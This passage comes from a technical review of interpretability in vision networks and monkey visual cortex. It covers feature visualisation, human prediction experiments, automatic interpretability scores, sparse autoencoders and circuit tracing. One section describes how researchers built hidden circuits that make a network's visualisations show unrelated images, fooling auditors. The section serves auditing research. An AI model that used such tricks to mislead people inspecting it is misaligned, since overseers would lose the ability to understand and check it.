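Lad and colleagues automated the step of turning a set of effective images into a description. They used V1 and V4 recordings from the same project as Karantzas and colleagues, with digital twins of 438 V1 cells and the 205 well-predicted V4 cells. For each cell, they selected the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses out of 1.2 million. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that handles text and images, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph without any information about the cell. It then used the 15 captions to write a short description of what the cell responds to. For cells with graded responses, it wrote a second description based on the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted responses.

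One V4 cell was described as responding to a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye. The model was instructed to use visual terms instead of object names, so it should describe a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight rather than an eye. This matters for the test because calling the feature an eye would exclude a wet pebble, which might drive the cell equally well.

To test a description, Lad and colleagues had Gemini turn it into 15 prompts for an image generator, varying the features described as irrelevant. They tried each generated image at different rotations, with small changes in position and size, and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response. A cell counted as a success if its predicted response to the best image reached a chosen percentile of its predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs. As a control, they ran the same search on random photographs.

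| Test | V1, from descriptions | V1, random photographs | V4, from descriptions | V4, random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| Driving: above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| Suppressing: below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| Suppressing: below the 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% | 78.9% | 0.0% |

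The figures are the shares of cells that passed. Images made from a paragraph of English did far better than random ones, which mainly counts against the suggestion that the main obstacle is a lack of words for what V4 cells respond to. Descriptions worked least well for suppression in V1, the area with the good formula. Lad and colleagues suggest that language is too coarse for exact orientations and spatial frequencies, or that image generators cannot draw them precisely. It's also possible that many different patterns suppress a V1 cell and a single description covers only some of them.

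The high score for driving V1 cells needs qualifying, because the search through all rotations found the right orientation whether or not the description gave it, and orientation is the main thing that distinguishes one V1 cell from another. The search also makes the test easier for any V4 cell that is selective for orientation. Lad and colleagues used it because their descriptions often didn't specify a feature's position, size or angle, all of which a Gabor function gives exactly.

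The test was also run entirely on the digital twins, so no monkey saw the new images. The networks behind the twins, the captioning model and the image generator had all learned from overlapping collections of photographs. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that this could make them agree with one another more than with a real cell. Random photographs scored far lower on the same twins, so shared training can't explain the whole result. But because of that shared training, it is still unclear how well the descriptions would work for images unlike ordinary photographs.

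A more basic limit is that the test shows that images fitting the description can drive the cell, but not that most of the images that drive the cell fit the description. Of the 1.2 million photographs, 60,000 lie above the 95th percentile, and each description came from only 15 of them. Suppose a cell responds most strongly to eyes and slightly less strongly to brickwork. Its top 15 photographs might all contain eyes, so the description would mention only eyes, and the cell would pass. The test would therefore miss some polysemantic cells, although it suggests that a typical cell's strongest images have something in common.

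The 23 per cent that Karantzas and colleagues could explain from a cell's best and worst images gives an idea of the gap. One could test whether a verbal description explains more or less than that by asking a model to predict the cell's response to random photographs from the description alone.

In a different kind of test, Lad and colleagues measured how similar each pair of cells was, first from the activity that the cells' best images produced across the population and then from the wording of their descriptions. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. Both correlations are well above chance, so the descriptions preserve some information about the relations between cells, but they lose a good deal of it.

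The descriptions also did not reveal new kinds of selectivity. They mentioned edges, spatial frequency and contrast for V1, and combinations of curvature, texture and colour for V4, much as decades of experiments had found. This is reassuring about the method, since nobody had specified which features to look for. V4 now has a separate paragraph for each of 205 cells, rather than a single formula with eight adjustable parameters like the one for V1.

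## Feature visualisation and tests of whether it helps people

Feature visualisation applies the technique behind the optimised images in the V4 experiments directly to artificial units. Researchers need no digital twin for this, because they can run the network to get a unit's exact response to any image. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009, and most later experiments tested the version in Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017). Until about 2020, nobody seems to have measured whether the images help people predict what a unit in an intermediate layer will do.

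### How to make an image for one unit

In a convolutional layer, researchers usually treat a unit's copies at different positions as one unit and average its activity over the image. Starting from random noise, the program adjusts the pixels to raise this average, a(x), just as in the V4 work. Without further constraints, the result is full of fine, noisy patterns that drive the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. Researchers therefore subtract penalties for unnatural images:

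x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − α · TV(x) − β · Σ x² ]

The program searches for the image x that maximises the quantity in brackets. TV(x), the total variation, is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The last term penalises extreme pixel values, and α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

In a row of five pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 adds 4 to the total variation. The smooth ramp 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 adds 0.25, and a single sharp edge, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, adds 1. So the penalty suppresses noise, but it also weakens real edges, which many units respond to.

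The program can also keep the image natural by shifting, rotating or rescaling it at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes build up. Or it can adjust the gratings that make up the image instead of the pixels, scaling them so that fine detail doesn't dominate. A third option is to search only among images that a generator trained on photographs can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

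Collecting the photographs that activate the unit most strongly would avoid these problems. But if they all show dogs on grass, it isn't clear whether the unit responds to the dogs, the grass or both. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes the response from what merely appears alongside the cause.

### What the images show at different depths

Much of this work used GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network also known as InceptionV1. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research blog post about the work, images generated from the network's first layers show edges, and those from later layers show textures, then patterns and finally parts of objects.

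*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes a similar progression in MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Many images for its early layers are striped patterns resembling Gabor functions. Images for the middle layers show honeycombs, grids, chequerboards and spirals, and those for the later layers show fur, eyes, flower-like shapes and animal-like forms. The optimised images for V4 cells, with their fur, grids and eye-like shapes, would fit somewhere between MobileNet's middle and late layers.

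They also made images for a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the picture can influence each other from the first layer. The images for its first two layers showed dots, lines and stripes, but by the fifth layer the patterns were complex and spread over the whole image.

People can describe the images from middle layers, but it's less clear that a label like "honeycomb" describes the unit. A honeycomb contains edges at several angles, corners and regular spacing, and the unit might respond to only one of these. Pospisil and colleagues found the same problem in AlexNet, where a unit that seemed to prefer sharp points was actually responding to long edges at one angle.

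### What a single best image leaves out

One unit in an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet appears to respond to a furry texture, although a viewer who saw only the first optimised image, which showed eyes and downward curves, might reasonably have concluded that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, with an extra term that pushed them to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they all had a furry texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

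The extra term, which the program tries to make as large as possible along with the activation, is

D = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

Here a and b are two of the images, and each G is a table with one entry for every pair of filters in a layer. An entry is the sum of the products of the two filters' responses across the image. Many of the texture statistics used for V2 also combine products of two filters' responses across an image. The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional to each other, so D is higher when the images have different textures.

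With this term, the images for one unit in a later layer showed several kinds of ball, and those for another showed cats, foxes and cars. The balls have an obvious common theme, but the second unit looks polysemantic. A single image would probably have shown only one of the things it responds to.

The diversity term pushes the images to differ, which can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes. All the images also drive the unit close to its maximum activity, so a pattern that drives it to 70 per cent of that maximum might never appear. With photographs, a researcher can look at examples from every level of activity.

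### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied the question with a two-choice test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit, and on the other, nine that activated it only weakly. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one of each kind, and participants had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and photographs in others.

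The first experiment tested ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, on 45 units from nine layers. The second tested 23 participants, ten of them experts, on 80 units from five layers, and also varied the number of reference images.

| Experiment and reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First: nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
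| Second: nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second: one strongest only | 65% | 73% |

Both kinds of image helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, people were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than other participants, and units picked by hand as interpretable were at most slightly easier than units picked at random.

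*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the accuracy of people's predictions with it minus their accuracy without it. In the first experiment, participants who saw no reference images scored close to chance. The synthetic images therefore added about 32 percentage points and the photographs about 42.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a fair answer for that purpose, but it leaves open whether synthetic images would be more useful for predicting responses to unusual images.

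Accuracy was fairly high in most layers and showed no clear trend with depth. If anything, the middle layers seemed slightly easier than the lowest and highest of the nine. The researchers had expected the early layers to be easier with synthetic images. However, the study tested only five units per layer, with ten answers per unit for each kind of reference image, so it could have missed a modest effect of depth.

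The test was also about as easy as the researchers could make it, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of activation. A few participants said they sometimes answered by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images, which someone could do without knowing what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues admit they were often surprised when people chose correctly.

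### Larger networks and harder choices

GoogLeNet was already old by 2023, and there were reasons to expect newer networks to be easier to interpret. In a network with more units, each unit might store fewer features. Networks trained on more images also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people recognise.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by running the same task online with nine networks. The networks had from 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) to 89 million, and were trained on one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of the answers passed the quality checks.

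With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images in all seven networks where the researchers compared the two. The researchers left two vision transformers out of this comparison because they didn't trust the available method for making synthetic images. Adversarial training made the synthetic images more useful, but not as useful as photographs.

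In most of the networks, a layer's position did not reliably predict its score. The two exceptions were CLIP networks, which learn to match pictures with captions, and whose later layers were clearly easier to interpret than their early ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets makes later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. But unlike the other networks, the CLIP networks also learned from captions, and a network trained to match words might well develop features that people have words for. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

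The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones nearer the middle of each unit's activation range. At the first step, the stronger photograph still activated the unit more than about 99 per cent of photographs did, but accuracy fell sharply with natural references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. Units that people had found easy at first did not necessarily stay easy.

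This result limits what the scores of 80 or 90 per cent show. People who have seen a unit's strongest images can recognise other very strong images, but they know much less about how the unit responds to everything else. The same limit applies to Lad and colleagues' descriptions of V4 cells.

The harder version would be unfair if a unit responded very strongly to one thing and moderately to another, because the reference images would reveal only the first. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activity of 15 units had a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster of very strong responses. They conclude that moderate and extreme photographs probably involve the same kind of behaviour. But a unit that responds to two unrelated themes could still produce a single peak, because the strength of a response doesn't show what is in the photograph.

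### An automatic judge

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would have cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim instead of participants for the same two-choice task. DreamSim is a model of human similarity judgements, which Karantzas and colleagues later used on V4.

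1. It calculates how similar the strongly activating test photograph, q⁺, is on average to the strongly activating references, E⁺, and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating references, E⁻. Call the result Δ⁺.
2. It does the same for the weakly activating test photograph, q⁻, to get Δ⁻.
3. It converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

   p = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)])

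4. It averages p over 20 versions of the task to get the unit's score.

The constant k controls how quickly the probability rises, and the researchers set it using 5 per cent of the units that people had rated. In an invented example, q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has averages of 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. Then Δ⁺ is 0.2 and Δ⁻ is −0.1, so with k = 6 the probability of a correct choice is 86 per cent.

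The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum possible given the noise in the human answers. The researchers also used the scores to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, then ran the task with 236 new participants, who found the first group easier and the second harder than randomly chosen units.

Because the measure needed no human judges, they could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score for each network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Scale alone had not made units easier to interpret on this measure. More accurate networks tended to have units that were slightly harder to interpret, with a correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and score.

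This larger sample also showed most clearly how scores changed with depth. The average score started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily through the middle, and dropped again in the last tenth. The low point came early, which does not fit a stall in the middle layers. The differences between averages were also small, at several percentage points, and scores varied a lot among units.

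Depth itself may not be the reason later layers had higher scores. Layers with more units also scored higher, as one would expect if wider layers have less superposition. Later layers in convolutional networks usually have more units than early ones, so width could explain some of the rise with depth. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this confound.

It is also unclear what a high score means. When the researchers tracked a network during training, the score was above chance before training began, apparently because many untrained units responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and plain shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high score indicates that a unit's strongest images look alike and differ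 from its weakest ones, which might be because the unit has a clear role or only because it responds to blue.

The score also can't distinguish a unit with a vague theme from one with two clear themes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate automatic measures of how clear a unit's common theme is and whether the unit has several distinct meanings.

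### Making a visualisation show the wrong thing

A visualisation that is easy to describe may not reflect what the unit normally does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by building units whose visualisations are unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

They started with a last-layer unit, F, that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and connected them through three new units:

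B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a very large number. When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. The new unit therefore responds to feathers, as the old one did. Feature visualisation starts from noise, so E is 0, C is zero and A equals D. The program then gradually changes the image to look like a doughnut. The classifier can easily distinguish these images from photographs because they don't look much like photographs at any stage.

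When the researchers added this circuit throughout the last layer, each unit's visualisation showed another unit's image, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small change, they could make units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

Borowski and colleagues had found that synthetic images usually activate a unit about ten times as strongly as photographs do. Geirhos's group used a similar gap in another network for a second method, which needed no classifier. They added a component to each unit in an intermediate layer. This component stays at zero for photographs and takes over at higher levels of activity. All 512 units then produced nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

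Nobody expects training to produce such a circuit by accident, so the demonstration matters most to an outside auditor examining a network that someone else built. Geirhos and colleagues tested ordinary networks differently. A synthetic image for the "cat" unit in GoogLeNet's last layer should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, however, its activity pattern differed from that of cat photographs about as much as the pattern for photographs of other things did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

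This shows that the synthetic image activates the "cat" unit by an unusual route, most unusual in the early and intermediate layers. The test doesn't directly assess visualisations of intermediate units. The researchers chose the last layer because its units have known labels, unlike those in the middle.

They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, doesn't guarantee better predictions for other images than always guessing halfway between the two values. This is because another network can share the same extremes and respond quite differently to other images. Trained units are evidently more regular than in this worst case, since participants in the two-choice experiments predicted their responses well above chance. But participants' accuracy fell when the photographs were less extreme, as the theorem would lead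 one to expect.

### Checks with photographs and ablation

The usual reply is that nobody should rely on a synthetic image alone. For the unit whose synthetic image shows doughnuts, a researcher who checked the photographs that activate it most would find feathers and know that something was wrong. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses and other methods, including photographs, to confirm them. They add that photographs are not a complete safeguard, because later work found ways to manipulate a unit's top examples too.

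Ablation, which means switching a unit off, tests the unit without depending on anyone's choice of pictures. Switching off the doctored unit should make the network worse at recognising feathers but not doughnuts. The result would be harder to interpret for a unit in an intermediate layer, because the damage may spread over many labels, or be slight if other units carry similar information. Ablation is better at showing whether such a unit matters than at showing what it responds to. Borowski and colleagues also mention a suggestion by Ari Morcos and colleagues that units with easily understood features are less important to the network than others.

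The more recent *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to make better images by imitating the activity that real photographs produce, instead of maximising the unit's activity. The method collects the patches of photographs that activate the unit most and records how activity is distributed within each channel of some earlier layers. It then adjusts a noise image until it produces similar distributions. An image with a hundred copies of the same eye would produce far too many high values, so the repetitive patterns of older visualisations mostly disappear. The method also weights each earlier unit by how much it contributes to the target unit, which keeps out features that are often present but contribute little, such as the grass behind a bird.

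One test of whether the images were recognisable used a separate network to classify the object in images made for a ResNet-50's output units. It was right for 67 per cent of the new method's images, compared with 13 per cent for those from MACO, a leading method from 2023, and 69 per cent for real photographs. In another test, 58 people rated how well images for inner units matched the photographs that activated those units most. The new method received roughly ten times as many high ratings as MACO.

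Some of that advantage is built in, because the method copies statistics from photographs of the same kind. The ratings also measure resemblance, whereas the two-choice task measured whether people could predict the unit's response. People had already done better at that task with photographs than with synthetic images, so the new images would have to provide information about the unit that their source photographs do not.

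## Ratings of interpretability layer by layer in vision models

The two-choice experiments mostly compared networks or kinds of reference image, so they provide only incidental evidence about depth. Two later works address depth more directly. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports human ratings for every layer of a vision transformer, with the lowest ratings in the middle. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the last layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) is the hardest to interpret. The essay also revises some well-known early findings about InceptionV1, which Cammarata helped to produce and now thinks he misread.

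### Curve detectors in an early layer

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed to understand InceptionV1 through its circuits, which are small sets of units and the weights that connect them. Their best example was a family of units in layer 3b, a fairly early layer, that each respond to curved lines and boundaries at a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors*, which Cammarata co-wrote, describes a long series of tests on these units, many of them on one unit, 379.

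- The researchers optimised images to activate the unit. The results always showed curves, even with an extra term that pushed the images to differ from one another.
- Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. His labels matched the activations fairly well, with clear curves at the right orientation producing the strongest ones.
- The team rotated photographs. As one unit in the family stopped responding, the next one started.
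- They drew artificial curves. The best of these activated a unit by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did.
- They drew angles and gradually rounded them off. The unit gave some response when either side of an angle lined up with its preferred curve, but it responded more as the angle became rounder.

The test with angles guards against the kind of mistake that Pospisil and colleagues had uncovered in AlexNet.

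The weights fit the same explanation. A curve detector in layer 3b gets positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, arranged along the path of the curve. Olah and colleagues also set the weights by hand according to this explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones. Units in the next layer use the curve detectors to find circles and spirals. The curve detectors therefore have something close to all four kinds of explanation: prediction, description, mechanism and use.

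Even this description of unit 379 is incomplete. The unit responds in about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. To weigh the weak responses, the researchers multiplied each level of activity by how often it occurs. For example, a unit that outputs 10 on 100 patches and 200 on 5 patches gets half its total output from each group. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of unit 379's output. The researchers think much of the rest comes from labelling mistakes, because a closer analysis revealed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had put in other groups. Still, the figure was 55 per cent for one of the best-studied units in any network, so calling a unit in a later layer interpretable may leave much of its output unexplained.

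### One unit for cats and cars

Unit 55 in layer 4e, much deeper in the network, responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that these things have no feature in common. The optimised images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious shared shape.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes polysemantic units as a serious obstacle to reading circuits. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, that connection could stand for any of 25 relations.

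Another circuit may show how such units arise. A unit in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The researchers expected to find a similar car unit in the next layer, but the car signal was spread over several units that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that sharing units between cars and dogs lets the network use fewer of them.

This was the only circuit they published as an example of superposition, but it helped persuade many researchers to look for patterns across units instead of studying one unit at a time.

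### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites the activity of a whole layer as a few active features from a large dictionary, in which each feature is a pattern across many units. The common TopK version uses two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

1. Take the layer's activity, x, which is a list with one number per unit, and subtract a fixed baseline, b.
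2. Multiply by the encoder weights, W_enc. This gives one score for each feature, and there are usually many more features than units.
3. Keep the k highest scores and set all the others to zero. The result, z, lists the active features and their strengths.
4. Multiply by the decoder weights, W_dec, which hold one pattern per feature, and add the baseline back. This gives x̂, the rebuilt activity.

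Training adjusts both sets of weights and the baseline to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Olshausen and Field did nearly the same calculation on patches of photographs. The main difference is that they penalized activity instead of setting a fixed limit of k features.

A hypothetical layer has two units, A and B, and three features. A cat activates A alone, a car activates B alone, and a dog activates both, with the pattern (0.7, 0.7), so both units are polysemantic. In this example, the SAE has learned these three patterns, the baseline is zero and k is 1.

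| The picture shows | Activity of A and B | Scores for cat, car and dog | Feature kept | Rebuilt activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 10, 0 | 10, 0, 7 | Cat, at 10 | 10, 0 |
| A dog | 7, 7 | 7, 7, 10 | Dog, at 10 | 7, 7 |
| A cat and a car | 10, 10 | 10, 10, 14 | Dog, at 14 | 10, 10 |

The SAE gets the first two pictures right, although neither unit alone would show whether the animal was a cat or a dog. In the last picture, it wrongly gives dog a very high value. The reconstructed activity is still correct, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the features actually present.

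Several groups have used SAEs on InceptionV1. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on the early layers and gave an example of an interpretable feature from each layer studied. The title refers to the curve detector family in 3b, which has few units for some orientations. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread across more than one layer, and notes that there is still no account of the whole network.

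Researchers can also look for patterns across units without SAEs. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, clustered a layer's activity and treated the centre of each cluster as a feature. They scored every feature by how similar its five most activating images looked to one another. The cluster features scored higher than both single units and SAE features. This result comes from an early layer of ResNet-50 because the similarity measure agreed reasonably well with people's answers in the first two of the network's four blocks, but not in the deeper ones. The measure is therefore of little help in determining whether deeper layers are harder to interpret, which is one reason to ask people.

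### Ratings for every layer of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. The running sum is called the residual stream.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer of three networks. The first network was trained on labelled photographs, the second, a CLIP network, on captioned images, and the third, DINOv2, on images alone. The researchers kept only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of a layer's variance.

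They then sampled 640 visualisations per layer, some for SAE features and some for raw units. Each showed the images that activated the feature or unit most strongly and marked the patch responsible. Raters judged whether each feature or unit was interpretable without knowing which kind it was. They answered "yes" (scored as 1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) and added a short explanation. The researchers rated the visualisations themselves and also recruited 16 people from outside the field, in case familiarity with such features made the researchers' own ratings too generous.

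Both groups rated the SAE features as clearly more interpretable than the raw units in every layer. They also generally rated early and late layers higher than middle ones. This is the most direct support in vision for the idea that middle layers are harder to interpret. SAEs are designed to undo superposition, in which several features share a unit. If superposition were the only obstacle and the SAEs had removed it, ratings of the SAE features should not have dipped in the middle layers.

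The researchers found that many middle-layer features were abstract and took a lot of effort to work out. Two examples are the narrow space between two objects and the vanishing point, where parallel lines such as railway tracks seem to meet. A few words describe each of these features well, but it was hard to notice what a set of very different photographs had in common.

Olah and colleagues had a similar experience with much earlier units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. These units puzzled the team at first, but they turned out to have a simple description and could plausibly help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. This suggests that the dip partly reflects how much time people have to look and how used they are to thinking about such features. More patient raters, or an AI model that can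 compare thousands of photographs, might reduce it.

Not all the middle-layer features were hard to interpret. The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer in each network, about 6,600 in total. In the earliest layers they found colours, lines and small local patterns. One feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fitted inside a single patch. A feature in a middle layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Whole objects became more common in the later layers. The ratings for the middle layers are therefore averages over both easy and hard features.

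### Whether a high rating means that people understand

A rating records whether someone thinks a feature makes sense, but a person can think so and still be unable to predict when the feature will be active.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested 377 participants on SAE features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs that activated the feature strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A score of 50 meant chance, and 100 meant a click on the most active spot. Others described the feature in their own words and stated how confident they were.

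| Network | Median score for location | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 3.68 |

The participants were most confident about DINOv2, the network whose features they located least accurately. Colin and colleagues conclude that a network can feel more interpretable than it is. A layer could also feel more interpretable than it is. People might readily say "yes" to a feature in a late layer because its photographs all show familiar objects, even if the feature responds only to part of the object or to the background.

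The study covered only the last layer of each network, so it doesn't show whether people's predictions would also be worse in the middle layers. It found that features active in a small, well-defined area were easier to interpret, and that a network's accuracy on standard tasks made no difference. By contrast, a gap between two objects is hard to point to because its meaning depends on what lies on either side. If middle layers have more features that represent such relations, people may find them harder to interpret even when each feature represents only one thing.

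Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the two-choice task. They kept the weakly activating reference photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the feature. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. People could still answer by elimination, as some of Borowski and colleagues' participants had. This advantage differs between networks, so it can reverse a ranking. It may well differ between layers too, which makes the small differences with depth in the earlier experiments hard to interpret.

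### Tracing a decision through the middle

A different test asks whether the features account for what the network does. For this, the researchers who rated the transformer layers built what they call a residual replacement model, a graph that links SAE features in neighbouring layers. They estimated the importance of a link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

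Here m is the network's score for the correct label, compared with the average for all labels, and u′ is the feature's median activity over many images. Suppose that u is 3 in this image and u′ is 1, that raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5, and that raising d by 1 raises m by 2. The importance of the link is then (3 − 1) × 0.5 × 2 = 2.

Starting from the most important features in the last layer, the method works backwards and keeps the features with the strongest links to those already chosen. The result is a circuit, C. Its faithfulness is the share of the network's score that survives when only the circuit is left working:

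faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

G is the whole graph and ∅ is the graph with nothing left in it. If the whole graph scores 12, the empty graph 2 and the circuit 11, the faithfulness is 90 per cent. The researchers tried circuits of many sizes on 1,500 images and combined the results into one figure per network.

| Network | Circuits of SAE features | Circuits of raw units | Random SAE features |
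|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 94.1% | 61.4% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% | 27.0% |

These scores are high, and a circuit has to pass through the middle layers to reach them. The middle steps are easy to follow in one circuit, which shows how the network identified a Granny Smith apple. The early layers contained features for the colour green. Layer 6 had a feature for round shapes, and layer 8 had one for round fruit. In layer 9, a feature for Granny Smiths combined the colour and the shape, and the network carried it through to the end.

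Another circuit showed that the network was mistakenly recognising freight cars partly by their graffiti, which often appears on them in the training photographs. When the researchers switched off the graffiti feature, the network became better at telling freight cars from other things with graffiti, and its overall accuracy barely changed. A similar correction for seven labels raised a measure of this ability from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect.

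Faithfulness doesn't measure whether anyone understands the features in a circuit, so a circuit made entirely of features that nobody understands could score 94 per cent. Some circuits also include the SAE's error, the part of a layer's activity that no feature explains. For example, a circuit for a feature that detects the left side of objects had an error term among its inputs. Because the links skip over the layers' internal calculations, the model shows which features affect which others, but not how the network computes the effects.

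The researchers also switched off a circuit's features in one layer and measured how far its features in later layers dropped. They dropped by about 54 per cent on average, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for random circuits. So the links reflect real effects inside the network, but the later features also depend on much that the circuit leaves out.

### A network whose last layer was the worst

InceptionV1 became harder to interpret towards its final layers. According to Cammarata, almost none of the units in the last layer before the labels seemed easy to interpret when researchers first studied it. The essay attributes this to the network's design, which made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools, which made the results look even more confused.

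Cammarata retrained the network with the kind of architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and the training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer units were easily interpretable, and the rest of the network was broadly legible too. Better tools can't explain the whole difference, because the original design produces messy late layers even when Cammarata retrains it today.

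The essay also reinterprets the two famous examples. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao 高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes the new account of the cat-and-car unit. Cammarata's team adjusted the optimisation so that the images would activate the network much as real photographs do, and also looked for images that lowered the unit's activity. They concluded that the unit detects V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame and the front of a car all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces reduce its activity. On this view, the unit was never polysemantic, and observers had missed what its images had in common.

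The units that seemed to detect dogs have also been redescribed as responding to symmetrical things that face the camera. The training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, so optimised images tended to turn into dogs. A car seen from the front is also symmetrical, which would explain why the car unit feeds into these units. Cammarata adds that superposition would require a later unit to use the combination of dog units as a hidden car signal, and that none does.

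These explanations are plausible, and Karantzas and colleagues' work on V4 gives another reason to look at images that suppress a unit as well as those that drive it. But Olah and colleagues were equally sure in 2020 that the cat-and-car unit had no shared feature, and it isn't obvious how a V shape accounts for the cats' legs. One could check the V explanation with tests like those on the curve detectors, by drawing Vs at many angles and widths, without fur or metal, and measuring how the unit's response changes as the point becomes rounder.

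### Recursive generalisation

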